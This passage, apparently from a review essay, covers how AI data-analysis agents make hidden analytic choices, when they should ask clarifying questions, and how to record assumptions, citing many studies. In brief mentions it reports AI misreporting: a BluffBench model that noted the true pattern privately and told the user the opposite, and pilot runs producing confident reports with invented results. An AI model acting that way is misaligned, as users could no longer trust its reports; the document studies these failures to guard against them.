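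Inspecting the data also creates more choices for a report to leave out. About 98% of the agents ran an analysis before they wrote any script, although their instructions partly encouraged this. Ordinary statistical tests assume that the analyst chose the analysis without looking at the results. If an agent compares two groups in ten independent ways and there is no real difference, the chance that at least one comparison passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the report includes only that comparison, the reader will probably take it for a real difference. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the other nine comparisons, and the reader has no reason to ask about them.

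### Lack of skill to judge them

Some readers can see a choice but cannot judge it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI analyses of a television company's sales. None had professional experience in programming or data science. They saw a plain-language explanation of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

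The researchers did a lot to make participants careful. Each task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate its methods in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. Participants still missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to spot. For example, the AI looked for the best level of advertising only within the range the company had tried before, and nobody raised the obvious possibility of spending more. Most participants also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays.

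The participants found 79 flaws between them, 72% of which involved technical content. Virk and Liu concluded that people struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, a marketing manager who knows that holidays affect sales may not think of them while reading about a statistical model. The study used Llama 3.1, an older model, so its results don't show how often current agents make such mistakes. But they suggest that a warning and some motivation may not be enough for readers to catch them.

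People with more technical experience often rely on simple checks too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 506 accounts in which researchers described a time they used AI for programming, much of it data work. Just over half described running the code to see if it worked, which would not reveal a misread zero. About 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

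The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their ability to do the task alone. Each account covered a single remembered task, and people may have checked more than they wrote down. Still, a colleague who feels sure about an AI's analysis may not have checked it thoroughly.

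### Matching the remedy to the cause

An agent can help readers who have too much material by showing less at a time and starting with the choices that affect the answer most. When readers lack information, the agent has to disclose those choices and what would change if it had chosen differently, though neither remedy gives readers the skill to judge what they see.

Virk and Liu tested two changes to AI analyses with 18 new participants. They divided some analyses into clearly separated steps, which made the existing information easier to find. In others, they also listed two alternatives for every step, which supplied missing information.

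Separating the steps helped participants notice one fairly obvious flaw. The AI was supposed to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Eight of nine participants noticed this when the steps were separate, compared with five of ten in the original survey. When the alternatives were added, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives were often technical and may have distracted people from a simple mistake.

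On four other tasks, participants who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Seeing other options may have encouraged them to think more critically. The groups were too small to support a firm conclusion, but adding information clearly has a downside when readers struggle to use it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found another drawback when they tested an interface that listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to evidence. Their 12 participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference too small to mean much. With the interface, they spent less time on the errors they caught, about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Disclosing assumptions can therefore make readers more confident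 without making them much better at finding errors.

When a user lacks the skill to judge a choice, someone else may have to judge it, or the agent may have to put it in terms the user understands. A café owner may have no opinion on whether to impute missing values (fill them in with estimates), but may well know that the till records a free coffee as zero. A data scientist who can explain imputation may not know how the till records sales.

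## Settling the question at the start and letting it change

An agent can avoid hiding some choices by settling them with the user before the main analysis. In a staged analysis, the agent first restates the request and looks at the data. It then lists the interpretations of the request that the data allow and asks only about those that matter.

### From a request to its readings

The question "How prevalent is adult high blood pressure in the United States?" leaves key terms undefined. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) use it as an example in *PublicAgent*, which describes a system that finds public datasets, analyzes them and writes a report, with a separate agent for each job. The first agent looks for up to three ambiguities in a question, such as a vague term, an unclear period or an undefined threshold. It proposes a precise replacement for each and asks the user to confirm it. Here, it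 would propose defining "adult" as aged 18 and over, and "high blood pressure" as diagnosed hypertension, meaning a reading of at least 140/90.

Users can answer such a question quickly, even if they know little about medicine. But the proposed wording combines two definitions. Someone whose medication works has a diagnosis but a normal reading, while someone who never sees a doctor may have a high reading and no diagnosis. A user who clicks "yes" has agreed to both definitions without choosing between them.

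PublicAgent settles the question's wording before it looks for data, so before it can check which definitions the data will support. If the only suitable dataset records diagnoses, asking the user about the threshold wastes their time. The agent only needs to explain what the column measures.

If the dataset contains both diagnoses and blood pressure readings, the definition of hypertension can change the result substantially. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 adults, of whom 250 have a diagnosis. Medication keeps 150 of them below 140/90, but the other 100 are still above it. Another 100 people have high readings but no diagnosis. Prevalence is then 25% by diagnosis, 20% by reading, and 35% if either counts. Starting at age 20 instead of 18 would probably change these figures very little.

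An agent can run all these calculations before it asks anything. The results show that it should ask about the definition but not the age limit. The agent can also use ordinary terms, for example by asking whether to count people whose medication keeps their blood pressure normal.

Montazeri and colleagues tested their system on 50 questions with five models. Without the agents that find and analyze data, the system often failed outright. Removing the clarifying agent did less harm, making the reports worse by an amount that depended on the model. However, the judge graded reports for factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence, so the grades are weak evidence of whether a user would have chosen the same definition.

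### When a question is worth asking

An agent's default is the reading of a request that it would use without asking. It should ask when the chance that this default is wrong, multiplied by the trouble of finding out later, is greater than the trouble of asking.

Suppose a wrong definition would take 40 minutes to correct after the report is finished, and answering a question takes the user 2 minutes. If there is a 30% chance that the user doesn't mean diagnosed hypertension, going ahead without asking adds an average of 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If there is a 2% chance that the user would object to starting at age 18, going ahead adds an average of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 minutes, so the agent should state that default and continue. With these figures, asking saves time on average when the chance of being wrong is above 5% (2 ÷ 40).

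The 40-minute figure applies only if the user notices the mistake, and readers of finished reports often don't. Suppose the user notices half the time and otherwise makes a decision that wastes 10 hours. A wrong default then loses 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 600 = 320 minutes on average. Even a 2% chance of being wrong means an expected loss of 6.4 minutes, so the agent should ask after all.

The rule also assumes that the user knows the answer. If there is only a one in ten chance that they do, asking in the 30% case saves an average of 1.2 minutes but takes 2. The agent would do better to ask someone else or report the result under both definitions.

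### Where the estimates come from

In practice, the agent has to estimate a figure like 30% itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal version of the rule, called REVOIR, in which a language model supplies the estimates. The agent lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates how users with each intention would answer a possible question, works out what it would do after each answer, and scores the results. It asks the question if the expected score, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer it, is higher than the score for acting immediately.

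The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When it could learn from examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, simulated users could correct an answer after receiving it. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, as the rule implies it should when corrections are easy. The other methods did not adapt this way.

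The estimates are only as good as the list of readings. An agent that never considers whether a zero might mean a skipped question will see no uncertainty to resolve. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer becomes useful only after a second question is answered.

A team that uses an agent regularly can take estimates from its own records, such as how often users overrode a default and how long the corrections took. But those records include only the mistakes someone noticed, so they make defaults look safer than they are. Running the agent several times can also help, since differences between runs show where more than one choice is plausible. Even if every run treats the zeros as real spending, they may all be wrong.

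### Why models tend to guess

Training usually rewards a model for one response at a time, which favors a complete answer over a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that tokenizes a text file, or splits it into units such as words. One response immediately supplies code that, without asking the user, also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words. Another asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors.

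A reward for helpfulness scored the first response higher, which looked more complete. A reward for correct code gave both responses zero, since the first contained a wrong solution and the second, which asked a question, contained none. The question scored far higher when the researchers simulated the next few turns and judged the whole conversation, because the answer to it led to working code.

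CollabLLM trains models on this kind of reward. For each possible response, a second language model plays the user in simulated continuations of the conversation, each lasting a few turns. The reward is the average score of these continuations. Each score combines how well the final result meets the user's goal with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for the amount of text. CollabLLM then uses these rewards to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to prefer higher-scoring responses.

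In simulated writing, coding and mathematics tasks, the trained model performed 18.5% better on average than the best alternative. This is a relative gain on low scores. The coding pass rate, for example, rose from 11% to 13%. In a user study, 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over."

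The training also produced more needless questions. On a question set it had not trained on, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 28% of cases where the question was already clear, up from about 10% for the untrained model. In ambiguous cases, it asked 53% of the time, up from 16%. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the costs in the rule, and it would not be for a monthly revenue table with agreed definitions.

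### Asking better questions

A later study suggests that training a model can reduce the number of questions it asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to describe a photograph so that an image generator could reproduce it. With the trained model, participants answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and produced images closer to the original. Each question was about 21 words longer, so some of the effort saved by answering fewer questions went into reading longer ones.

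These participants could look at the photograph whenever they wanted. Someone exploring a new dataset has no such picture of the finished analysis, and may not be able to answer even a well-chosen question until they see the first results.

Asking more questions can make a model perform worse. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how the user would reply to a draft and to revise the draft before showing it. After training, the model almost never asked questions about mathematics problems, which were fully stated, but often asked about writing tasks, which left most of the document open. When the researchers pushed it to keep asking in every domain, its scores fell in all of them. The study used simulated users.

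An agent can ask for clarification at the right times and still get the analysis wrong. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a trained model chose correctly between asking and answering about 94% of the time, but only about 35% of its final answers were correct.

### What agents do with incomplete tasks

Agents often carry on when important information is missing. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, including sales reports and summaries of access logs. One version was complete. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Context includes details such as which data source is authoritative, and constraints are rules about what the agent may do. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, making 20,160 runs.

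The agents received no reply when they asked a question. To estimate the effect of a reply, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task.

| Version of the task | Finished | Finished within the constraints | Estimate if questions had received answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
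| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, most runs did not finish, so a user would at least have seen that something was wrong. Agents with missing constraints finished as often as those with complete instructions, but never within the constraints. This is partly because they were scored on rules that nobody had told them. But users also expect agents to follow unstated rules when they forget to mention, for example, that an analysis should leave out test accounts, and the report they get still looks complete.

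Answers to the agents' questions would have helped most when goals were missing and little when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the answer to one question would restore everything the researchers removed.

How often an agent asked depended more on its harness than on its model. Agents running in NullClaw asked in about 27% of the incomplete runs, while those in the other three harnesses asked in 9% to 11%. Someone choosing an agent therefore can't predict from the model alone how often it will ask. Extra reasoning may not help either, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

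### How goals change during the work

Questions asked at the start can settle only what the user already knows, and users add to their requests once they see results. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 638 real conversations with AI systems, including 92 about data analysis. The study used language models to divide each goal into specific requirements and trace who had introduced or influenced each one.

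Users did 75% to 89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the type of task. They mostly set the overall direction, while the models contributed more to the details. In data analysis, the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. A user can therefore set the question and still leave the model many of the decisions about how to answer it.

The researchers also examined a sample of 30 requirements that users had added. In about 60% of the cases where the assistant influenced the user, it produced something, such as a draft, that made the user realize what else they wanted. The sample is small, but it suggests that an early partial result can bring out requirements that an opening question would miss.

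Autonomous agents introduced far fewer explicit requirements than chat assistants. In data analysis, their share was about 6%, compared with 47% for chat assistants. The agents may have made just as many choices but left more of them unstated. These agents used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### When to return to the question

The agent should go back to the user after some results, even if the code works. The data may be unable to answer the question, for example because only 12 people in a region have a recorded blood pressure. The answer may depend on a definition that seemed harmless at the start. A result may also suggest that the user needs to ask a different question. If half the people with high readings have no diagnosis, a health department that asked about prevalence may care more about who is undiagnosed.

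Agents are better at handling obstacles than at noticing that the goal has changed. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 command-line tasks in which a scripted user revealed information gradually, corrected the agent and changed the requirements. Across 11 models, agents updated their plans after an obstacle in 80.2% of the relevant scenarios, but recognized that the goal had widened in only 51.7%.

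Agents also tended to follow the latest instruction at the expense of earlier ones. They passed 98.8% of scenarios with successive changes to the requirements, but kept earlier constraints in 54.4% and handled conflicts between instructions correctly in 29.3%. For example, an agent might add a breakdown by age when asked, but forget that the user had excluded pregnant women at the start. An agent's replies don't reliably show whether it remembered. Agents that lost a constraint and violated it in the final work had often still passed every check on how they communicated.

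In RealCLI, agents did not complete more tasks overall when a user took part in the work. With the Claude Code harness, they passed 46.8% of tasks with a user and 47.4% with complete instructions from the start. Many individual results did change, with about 18% of runs going from failure to success when a user took part and a similar share going from success to failure. Data analysis was among the areas where interaction tended to help. Complete instructions are also a demanding baseline, since few real users can write them at the start.

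### Recording the change

Because agents lose track of earlier instructions, the current question needs a written record outside the conversation. When the question changes, the agent can add an entry with the old wording, the new wording, the result that prompted the change, and the constraints that still apply. For the health department, it might read:

The original question was "What share of adults have high blood pressure?" Of the 200 people with high readings, 100 had no diagnosis, so the question became "Among adults with readings of at least 140/90, what share have no diagnosis?" The analysis still covers people aged 18 and over and excludes pregnant women. The new question is exploratory because it came from these data.

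The user should approve the entry before the agent continues, because otherwise the agent may answer an easier question than the one the user asked. The entry also shows which earlier results need updating.

### Changing the question until something looks significant

The last line of the record matters because a question cannot be independently tested on the data that suggested it. Suppose a supplement has no effect on blood pressure. A user compares people who take it with people who don't and finds no difference, then tries only men, only people over 60, a different threshold, and finally only people who have taken it for a year. Each attempt raises the chance of a false finding, just as it does when an agent runs many comparisons and reports one. With five independent comparisons, the chance would be about 23%. These groups overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above the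 5% for a single comparison.

In a staged analysis, the user takes part in the search, and every stopping point is another chance to change something and try again. Each change can seem reasonable at the time. A one-shot report that tests only the question as the user first wrote it avoids the danger of these repeated attempts.

A useful check on a change is whether the user would have made it if the result had gone the other way. Excluding people whose blood pressure is recorded as zero meets this test, because no living person has that reading. A user who switches to people over 60 because the first comparison found nothing would not have switched if it had found a difference.

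If the record contains every version of the question, the agent can apply a stricter test. With five versions, requiring each to pass at the 1% level keeps the overall chance of a false finding below 5%. But the record won't include every pattern the user looked for in a chart and dismissed.

Fresh data provide a better safeguard. The team can set aside a random half of the rows before anyone looks at the data, explore the other half freely, and then test the final question once on the rows it set aside. Since agents usually inspect a dataset almost immediately, the harness has to keep the agent from reading those rows. Halving the sample makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as large. For a simple estimate of prevalence, the safeguard may not justify that loss of precision, and it may be enough to report the figure under each reasonable definition.

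The same danger affects the agent's opening question. If the agent asks the user to choose a definition and shows that the options give 20%, 25% and 35%, the user may pick the one with the most convenient result. The agent can instead say that the results differ by up to 15 percentage points, and reveal which definition gives which result only after the user has chosen.

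## Showing assumptions so that users can check and change them

An agent keeps making choices after its opening questions. The user can check these choices only if the agent writes them down in a form that is easy to read and change. A useful record of an assumption includes the choice, the evidence for it in the data, the main alternative, the effect on the answer, and who made the choice.

### A record for the two zeros

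In the spending survey, two of the five customers in North have a zero. An agent that keeps those zeros could record the assumption like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | The two zeros in North are real spending, so they stay in the average. |
| Evidence in the data | Two of five values in North are zero, and none in South. The lowest other value is 7. The column has no blank cells. |
| Main alternative | Two people skipped the question, so the average should leave them out. |
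| Effect on the answer | With the zeros, South leads by 1.8. Without them, North leads by 3. |
| Who decided | The agent, by default. No one has confirmed it. |

The evidence should include anything that counts against the choice. For example, a column with no blanks could mean that everyone answered, or that the survey software stored skipped questions as zeros. Whoever set up the survey can probably find out which in a few minutes, and the effect on the result of the analysis shows that this is worth checking.

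The last entry shows whether a person chose the assumption or the agent set it by default. Without it, someone who returns to the analysis a month later could mistake the agent's guess for a company rule. If the survey manager confirms that the software stores skipped questions as zeros, the agent can switch to the alternative and record the manager's name and reason.

As with the blood pressure definitions, the agent can wait until the user has chosen before showing which option favors which region. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar approach in a system for mapping the choices in many analyses of the same data. The system's viewer shows how much each choice contributes to differences in the results, but not the direction in which each option would move a result.

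### Assumptions the user can edit

Kazemitabaar and colleagues let users edit the model's assumptions before it writes any code. Following their template, the model writes pairs of an assumption and an action, each four to seven words long. For the spending column, the assumption might be "Zeros mean nothing was spent" and the action "keep zeros in the average." The user could change these to "Zeros mean the question was skipped" and "leave zeros out of the average," and the model would write its code from the new version.

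One of their two interfaces, Phasewise, covers the whole task at once and lists the pairs under the columns they concern. The user can edit, add or remove pairs, delete an irrelevant column, or add one the model missed. The model then drafts a plan, which the user can also edit, and finally writes the code. The other interface, Stepwise, handles one small goal at a time, such as cleaning a column. For each goal, it shows the assumptions, then the code and its output.

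Attaching an assumption to a column lets users see it next to some of the evidence they need to check it. In Phasewise, the user can open a column's statistics, including a table of how often each value occurs. In one task, participants had to find popular television dramas with only one genre. One participant saw in the statistics that some dramas had the genre "Unknown" and immediately changed the assumption for that column. Users could also ask a side question, such as how a column's values are distributed, without interrupting the main analysis.

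Being able to edit an assumption may also encourage people to question it. One participant said that when they couldn't edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it." But a pair this short can't include the main alternative to the assumption or its effect on the answer. Someone who has never wondered what a zero means could read "Zeros mean nothing was spent" and see no reason to change it.

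### Ranking assumptions by their effect

An agent can find out which assumptions deserve the user's attention by changing them one at a time and checking how the answer changes. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a coding agent that does this after validating the original analysis. The agent should first show the user the assumptions that reverse the conclusion when changed, then those that change only the size of the result.

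Changing one assumption at a time can miss assumptions that matter only in combination. Suppose the agent leaves out the zeros and compares medians, so that North leads 12 to 9. If it uses means instead, North still leads 12 to 9. If it keeps the zeros and still compares medians, North leads 10 to 9. Both assumptions look harmless, but changing them together puts South ahead 9 to 7.2.

Running every combination avoids the problem. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, call this a multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice in preparing the data and repeats the analysis for every combination of them. The aim is to show how fragile a result is and which choices it depends on. Steegen et al. varied only the preparation of the data, but the same method works for the choice between a mean and a median. The spending survey has four combinations:

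| Zeros | Measure | North | South | Region that leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Mean | 7.2 | 9 | South |
| Kept | Median | 10 | 9 | North |
| Left out | Mean | 12 | 9 | North |
| Left out | Median | 12 | 9 | North |

North leads in three combinations and South in one, but the combinations aren't equally good, so this doesn't mean North is 75% likely to be ahead. If the zeros are real and the user wants to know the average revenue per customer, the first row is the right one, and South leads. Only a user comparing means needs to find out whether the zeros are real.

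Steegen et al. applied the method to a published study of 275 women, which had found that the link between fertility and religiosity depended on whether a woman was single. One answer to the relationship question was "dating or involved with only one partner." The original researchers counted these women as single, but they could also have counted them as in a relationship or left them out. This choice and four others produced 120 consistent combinations. The published result was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but only seven of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. That is about 6%, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect.

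Eight choices with two options each give 256 combinations, and 20 such choices give more than a million. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes a way to limit the number. One agent lists the possible options, and another rejects the invalid ones and picks the four to eight choices likely to matter most. A script then runs the combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them. When applied to ten published papers, the process cost a median of $56 and took about three hours of agent time per paper.

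Gao and Xiao rank choices by how much each changes the share of combinations of choices that support the published conclusion. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of combinations with the original definition of the outcome and in 2% with an alternative, a difference of 56 percentage points. By this measure, the two choices in the spending survey matter equally. South leads in half the combinations that keep the zeros and in none that leave them out, and in half that use means and none that use medians.

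The text of the ten papers mostly omitted the choices most able to overturn a conclusion, so human researchers leave out important assumptions too. Gao and Xiao point out that a conclusion that depends on one defensible choice isn't necessarily wrong.

### Many analysts, one dataset

A multiverse analysis covers only the options that someone thought of. Many-analysts studies instead give the same data and question to independent teams and compare their results. In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues had 29 teams test whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) report in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that 20 of the teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

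Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from large negative to large positive effects, and the teams' design choices explained very little of the variation. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses, since it included different measures of immigration and six areas of policy, such as pensions and housing. Some of the teams may have disagreed because they were answering different questions. An agent can also change the question by making a seemingly technical choice, such as between a mean and a median, which determines whether the answer is about total revenue or the typical customer.

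AI agents have made such studies much cheaper. Gao and Xiao modeled theirs on a study of financial markets that involved 164 human teams and about 27 person-years of work. Their version used 150 Claude Code agents, took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. Each agent tested six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in their answers about volume.

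Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the agents' disagreement over which measure to use. When the agents then saw the five top-rated reports, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes and attribute them largely to imitation. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work may therefore not be good evidence that they are right.

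Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four models. An AI auditor checked the full log of each run, because some pilot runs had produced confident reports with entirely invented results. The auditor passed 67% of the analyses. Even among those, estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive.

The wording of the request also affected the conclusions. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents a skeptical view of the hypothesis and strongly encouraged others to search for support. The encouraged agents reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

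In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of human teams. In a separate test, the agents tried to reproduce an earlier study of the same question. When they had only its written methods, they had to guess how the original analysis treated a household income of 999,996, a code for "no answer," because neither the paper nor its supplement explained this. This gap and three similar ones changed the number of people in the analysis by up to about 1,000 for each outcome. With the original code, the agents reproduced every result.

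Experts often cannot tell from a description of one analysis that other analyses would have given a different answer. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The two sides tended to reach different and often opposing conclusions, yet 86% of the 160 reported analyses passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts also reviewed a sample of 40, and most of them found no major error in 78% of the sample.

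These reviewers saw a summary of the main choices in the reported analysis, including who was in the sample and which statistical model the agent used. They did not see the other 99 analyses. The record therefore needs to include the main alternative and its effect, as well as the choices.

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to shift results on immigration, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that it changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. The studies used different models and instructions. Their findings may also differ partly because Miao and colleagues made each agent choose one result from 100, which created more opportunity for the belief to influence what the agent reported.

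### OpenAI's in-house data agent

OpenAI has built an agent that shows its assumptions to employees who ask about company data. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a platform with more than 3,500 users and 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. Only some tables include people who use ChatGPT without logging in, so the choice of table can change the answer.

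The agent summarizes its assumptions and steps beside each answer. It also links to the results of the queries it ran, so employees can inspect the data behind a number. If a request is unclear, the agent asks a question and uses a default if nobody replies. For example, it may assume that a question about business growth refers to the last 7 or 30 days. An assumption record should mark that period as the agent's decision, since the user may never have seen the question.

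The agent gets much of the evidence for its assumptions from outside the tables, including experts' descriptions of the data, the code that produces each table, and internal documents. For example, when an employee asked why use of connectors had dipped in December, the agent explained that a logging fault had begun on November 13, so records were missing and the figures were too low.

When an employee corrects the agent, the agent offers to save the correction for that employee or for everyone. A saved correction can settle an assumption for later analyses, although a mistaken one could carry over to them too.

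OpenAI wrote this account itself and doesn't report how often employees read the assumptions or find a wrong one. It tests the agent by comparing its queries and results with those that staff produced by hand. This measures whether the answers are right, but not whether the summaries help people notice wrong ones. The links are probably a stronger safeguard than the summaries, because they let employees see what the queries returned instead of the agent's description of it.

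### When the list is too long

An agent that records everything may produce a list that nobody reads. Balaji and colleagues extracted 3,946 decisions from 223 analyses of the soccer data, or about 18 per analysis. With five entries for each decision, a user would have about 90 to read. In the experiment with editable assumptions, participants felt more overwhelmed by Phasewise than by an ordinary chat, and one found some assumptions irrelevant to the task.

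The agent can keep most of these decisions in the background. Balaji and colleagues grouped the decisions into 317 distinct choices. Only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and also divided the analysts substantially. For most of the others, either the analysts largely agreed or few of them faced the choice.

A short list of assumptions explains more of the variation in results for some questions than for others. In Gao and Xiao's study of trading data, the most important choice explained 95%, 88% and 62% of the variation for three hypotheses, but at most 21% for the other three. When no single choice explains most of the variation, the agent should also report the range of results across all reasonable combinations of choices. Otherwise, a user who has settled the top two or three assumptions may think the answer is more certain than it is.

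### Assumptions the agent does not notice

Running many copies of an agent may not reveal an assumption they all share. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the data, while 58% of the human teams in the earlier study had measured relative changes. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit a trend line.

Using a model from another company can add some variety to the assumptions. For example, 60 of the 150 Claude agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents. But two models can still miss the same alternative.

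Checks computed from the data can find problems that the agent didn't look for. Before the analysis starts, a program can go through every column and flag values that occur often and lie far from the rest. It would find the zeros in a column where every other value is at least 7, and probably the 999,996 in the income data. It can also count missing values in each group and compare the number of rows before and after every join. The agent then has to write a record for each flag or explain why it doesn't matter.

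A program can also search the code for every filter, join and replacement. This would reveal that an agent had dropped the zeros, but not that it had kept them, because code that averages a column includes zeros automatically. Catching that assumption requires the data checks. Neither kind of check can identify a method nobody has considered, so an important analysis still needs someone who knows the field.

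### When the written account does not match the code

The model also writes the list of assumptions, and the list may not match what the code did. In BluffBench, a model recorded the true pattern in its private scratch pad and then reported the opposite to the user.

Balaji and colleagues compared text with code in 204 reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about the soccer data. They could recover about 64% of the decisions in the code from these reports alone, and 53% from the reports of 19 human teams. When an AI report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the human teams. When the researchers compared text and code side by side, they found no mention of about 7% to 9% of decisions. That rate is uncertain, because it roughly doubled when they used a different model to make the comparison.

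A report's conclusion can also change while its numbers barely change. Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the immigration hypothesis. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, but the estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for what counted as support. Users can guard against this by agreeing on the rule before they see any results and having a script apply it.

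Scripts can produce or check much of the assumption record too. If the record lists North's zeros as excluded, a program can confirm that the mean uses three rows instead of five. The same check would catch a problem that Kazemitabaar and colleagues observed, where the model sometimes wrote code that didn't include a user's edit. To show how an assumption affects the answer, the system should run the analysis with the alternative, because a model's guess about the effect would also need checking.

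Gao and Xiao apply this principle throughout their system. Scripts generate every number in the final report, and a separate agent reviews the code before anyone uses the results. Across the ten papers, these reviews found five problems serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test, and its output would have looked plausible. Counting rows would not have exposed that mistake, and finding it took a reviewer who understood the method. Likewise, a program can confirm that North's mean leaves out two customers, but it can't confirm that they should have been left out.

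## Deciding how far the agent runs before it stops

A record of an assumption is most useful before later work depends on that assumption. An agent that runs to the end without stopping may have based every chart on its interpretation of the zeros by the time the user sees the record. But if it stops after every line of code, the user has to keep coming back when there is little to look at.

Suppose the spending survey has grown into a project with six stages. The agent joins the tables, cleans the values, defines the measure of spending, compares the regions, looks for differences by age, and writes up the findings. It could run in four ways:

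| How the agent runs | What the user does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | Reads a complete report | The question and definitions are settled, or the answer is easy to check |
| A stop after each phase | Reviews a finished piece of work, such as the cleaned data | Later work depends heavily on earlier choices |
| A stop after each small step | Reacts to one table or chart and chooses the next step | The user is exploring unfamiliar data |
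| A long run that the user can watch | Follows the findings and redirects the agent when necessary | The analysis has many branches, and the user has time to follow them |

An agent can combine these. It might explore the survey with the user in small steps, then produce the final tables without stopping.

### When a complete report is the better choice

An agent rarely needs to stop when answering a recurring question. If a company wants the same revenue table every month, someone has already checked the definitions, and the agent can rerun the approved code. If it stopped each time, the user would have to approve the same choices again, and after a few months they would probably click "Continue" without reading. The agent should stop only if something has changed, such as a new column or an unusual number of blank values.

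Some answers are much easier to check than the work behind them. If the regional sales in a report have to add up to the total in the company's accounts, comparing the two tests much of the analysis. This won't catch a sale assigned to the wrong region, because the total stays the same, but it takes a minute and might make it unnecessary to review every stage.

Other users, such as a manager who needs one figure for a meeting, want only the result. If the figure matters, a colleague who knows the data can review the full report.

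A complete run also helps in exploratory work. While the agent is still cleaning the survey, nobody knows whether the zeros will change which region leads, and the agent can find out only by finishing the comparison both ways. Kazemitabaar and colleagues warn that frequent stops can lead to "premature commitment", where users choose a direction before they understand its consequences. They suggest that tools first attempt the whole task, then give the user many opportunities to check and steer. The user would then have to treat the first result as a draft.

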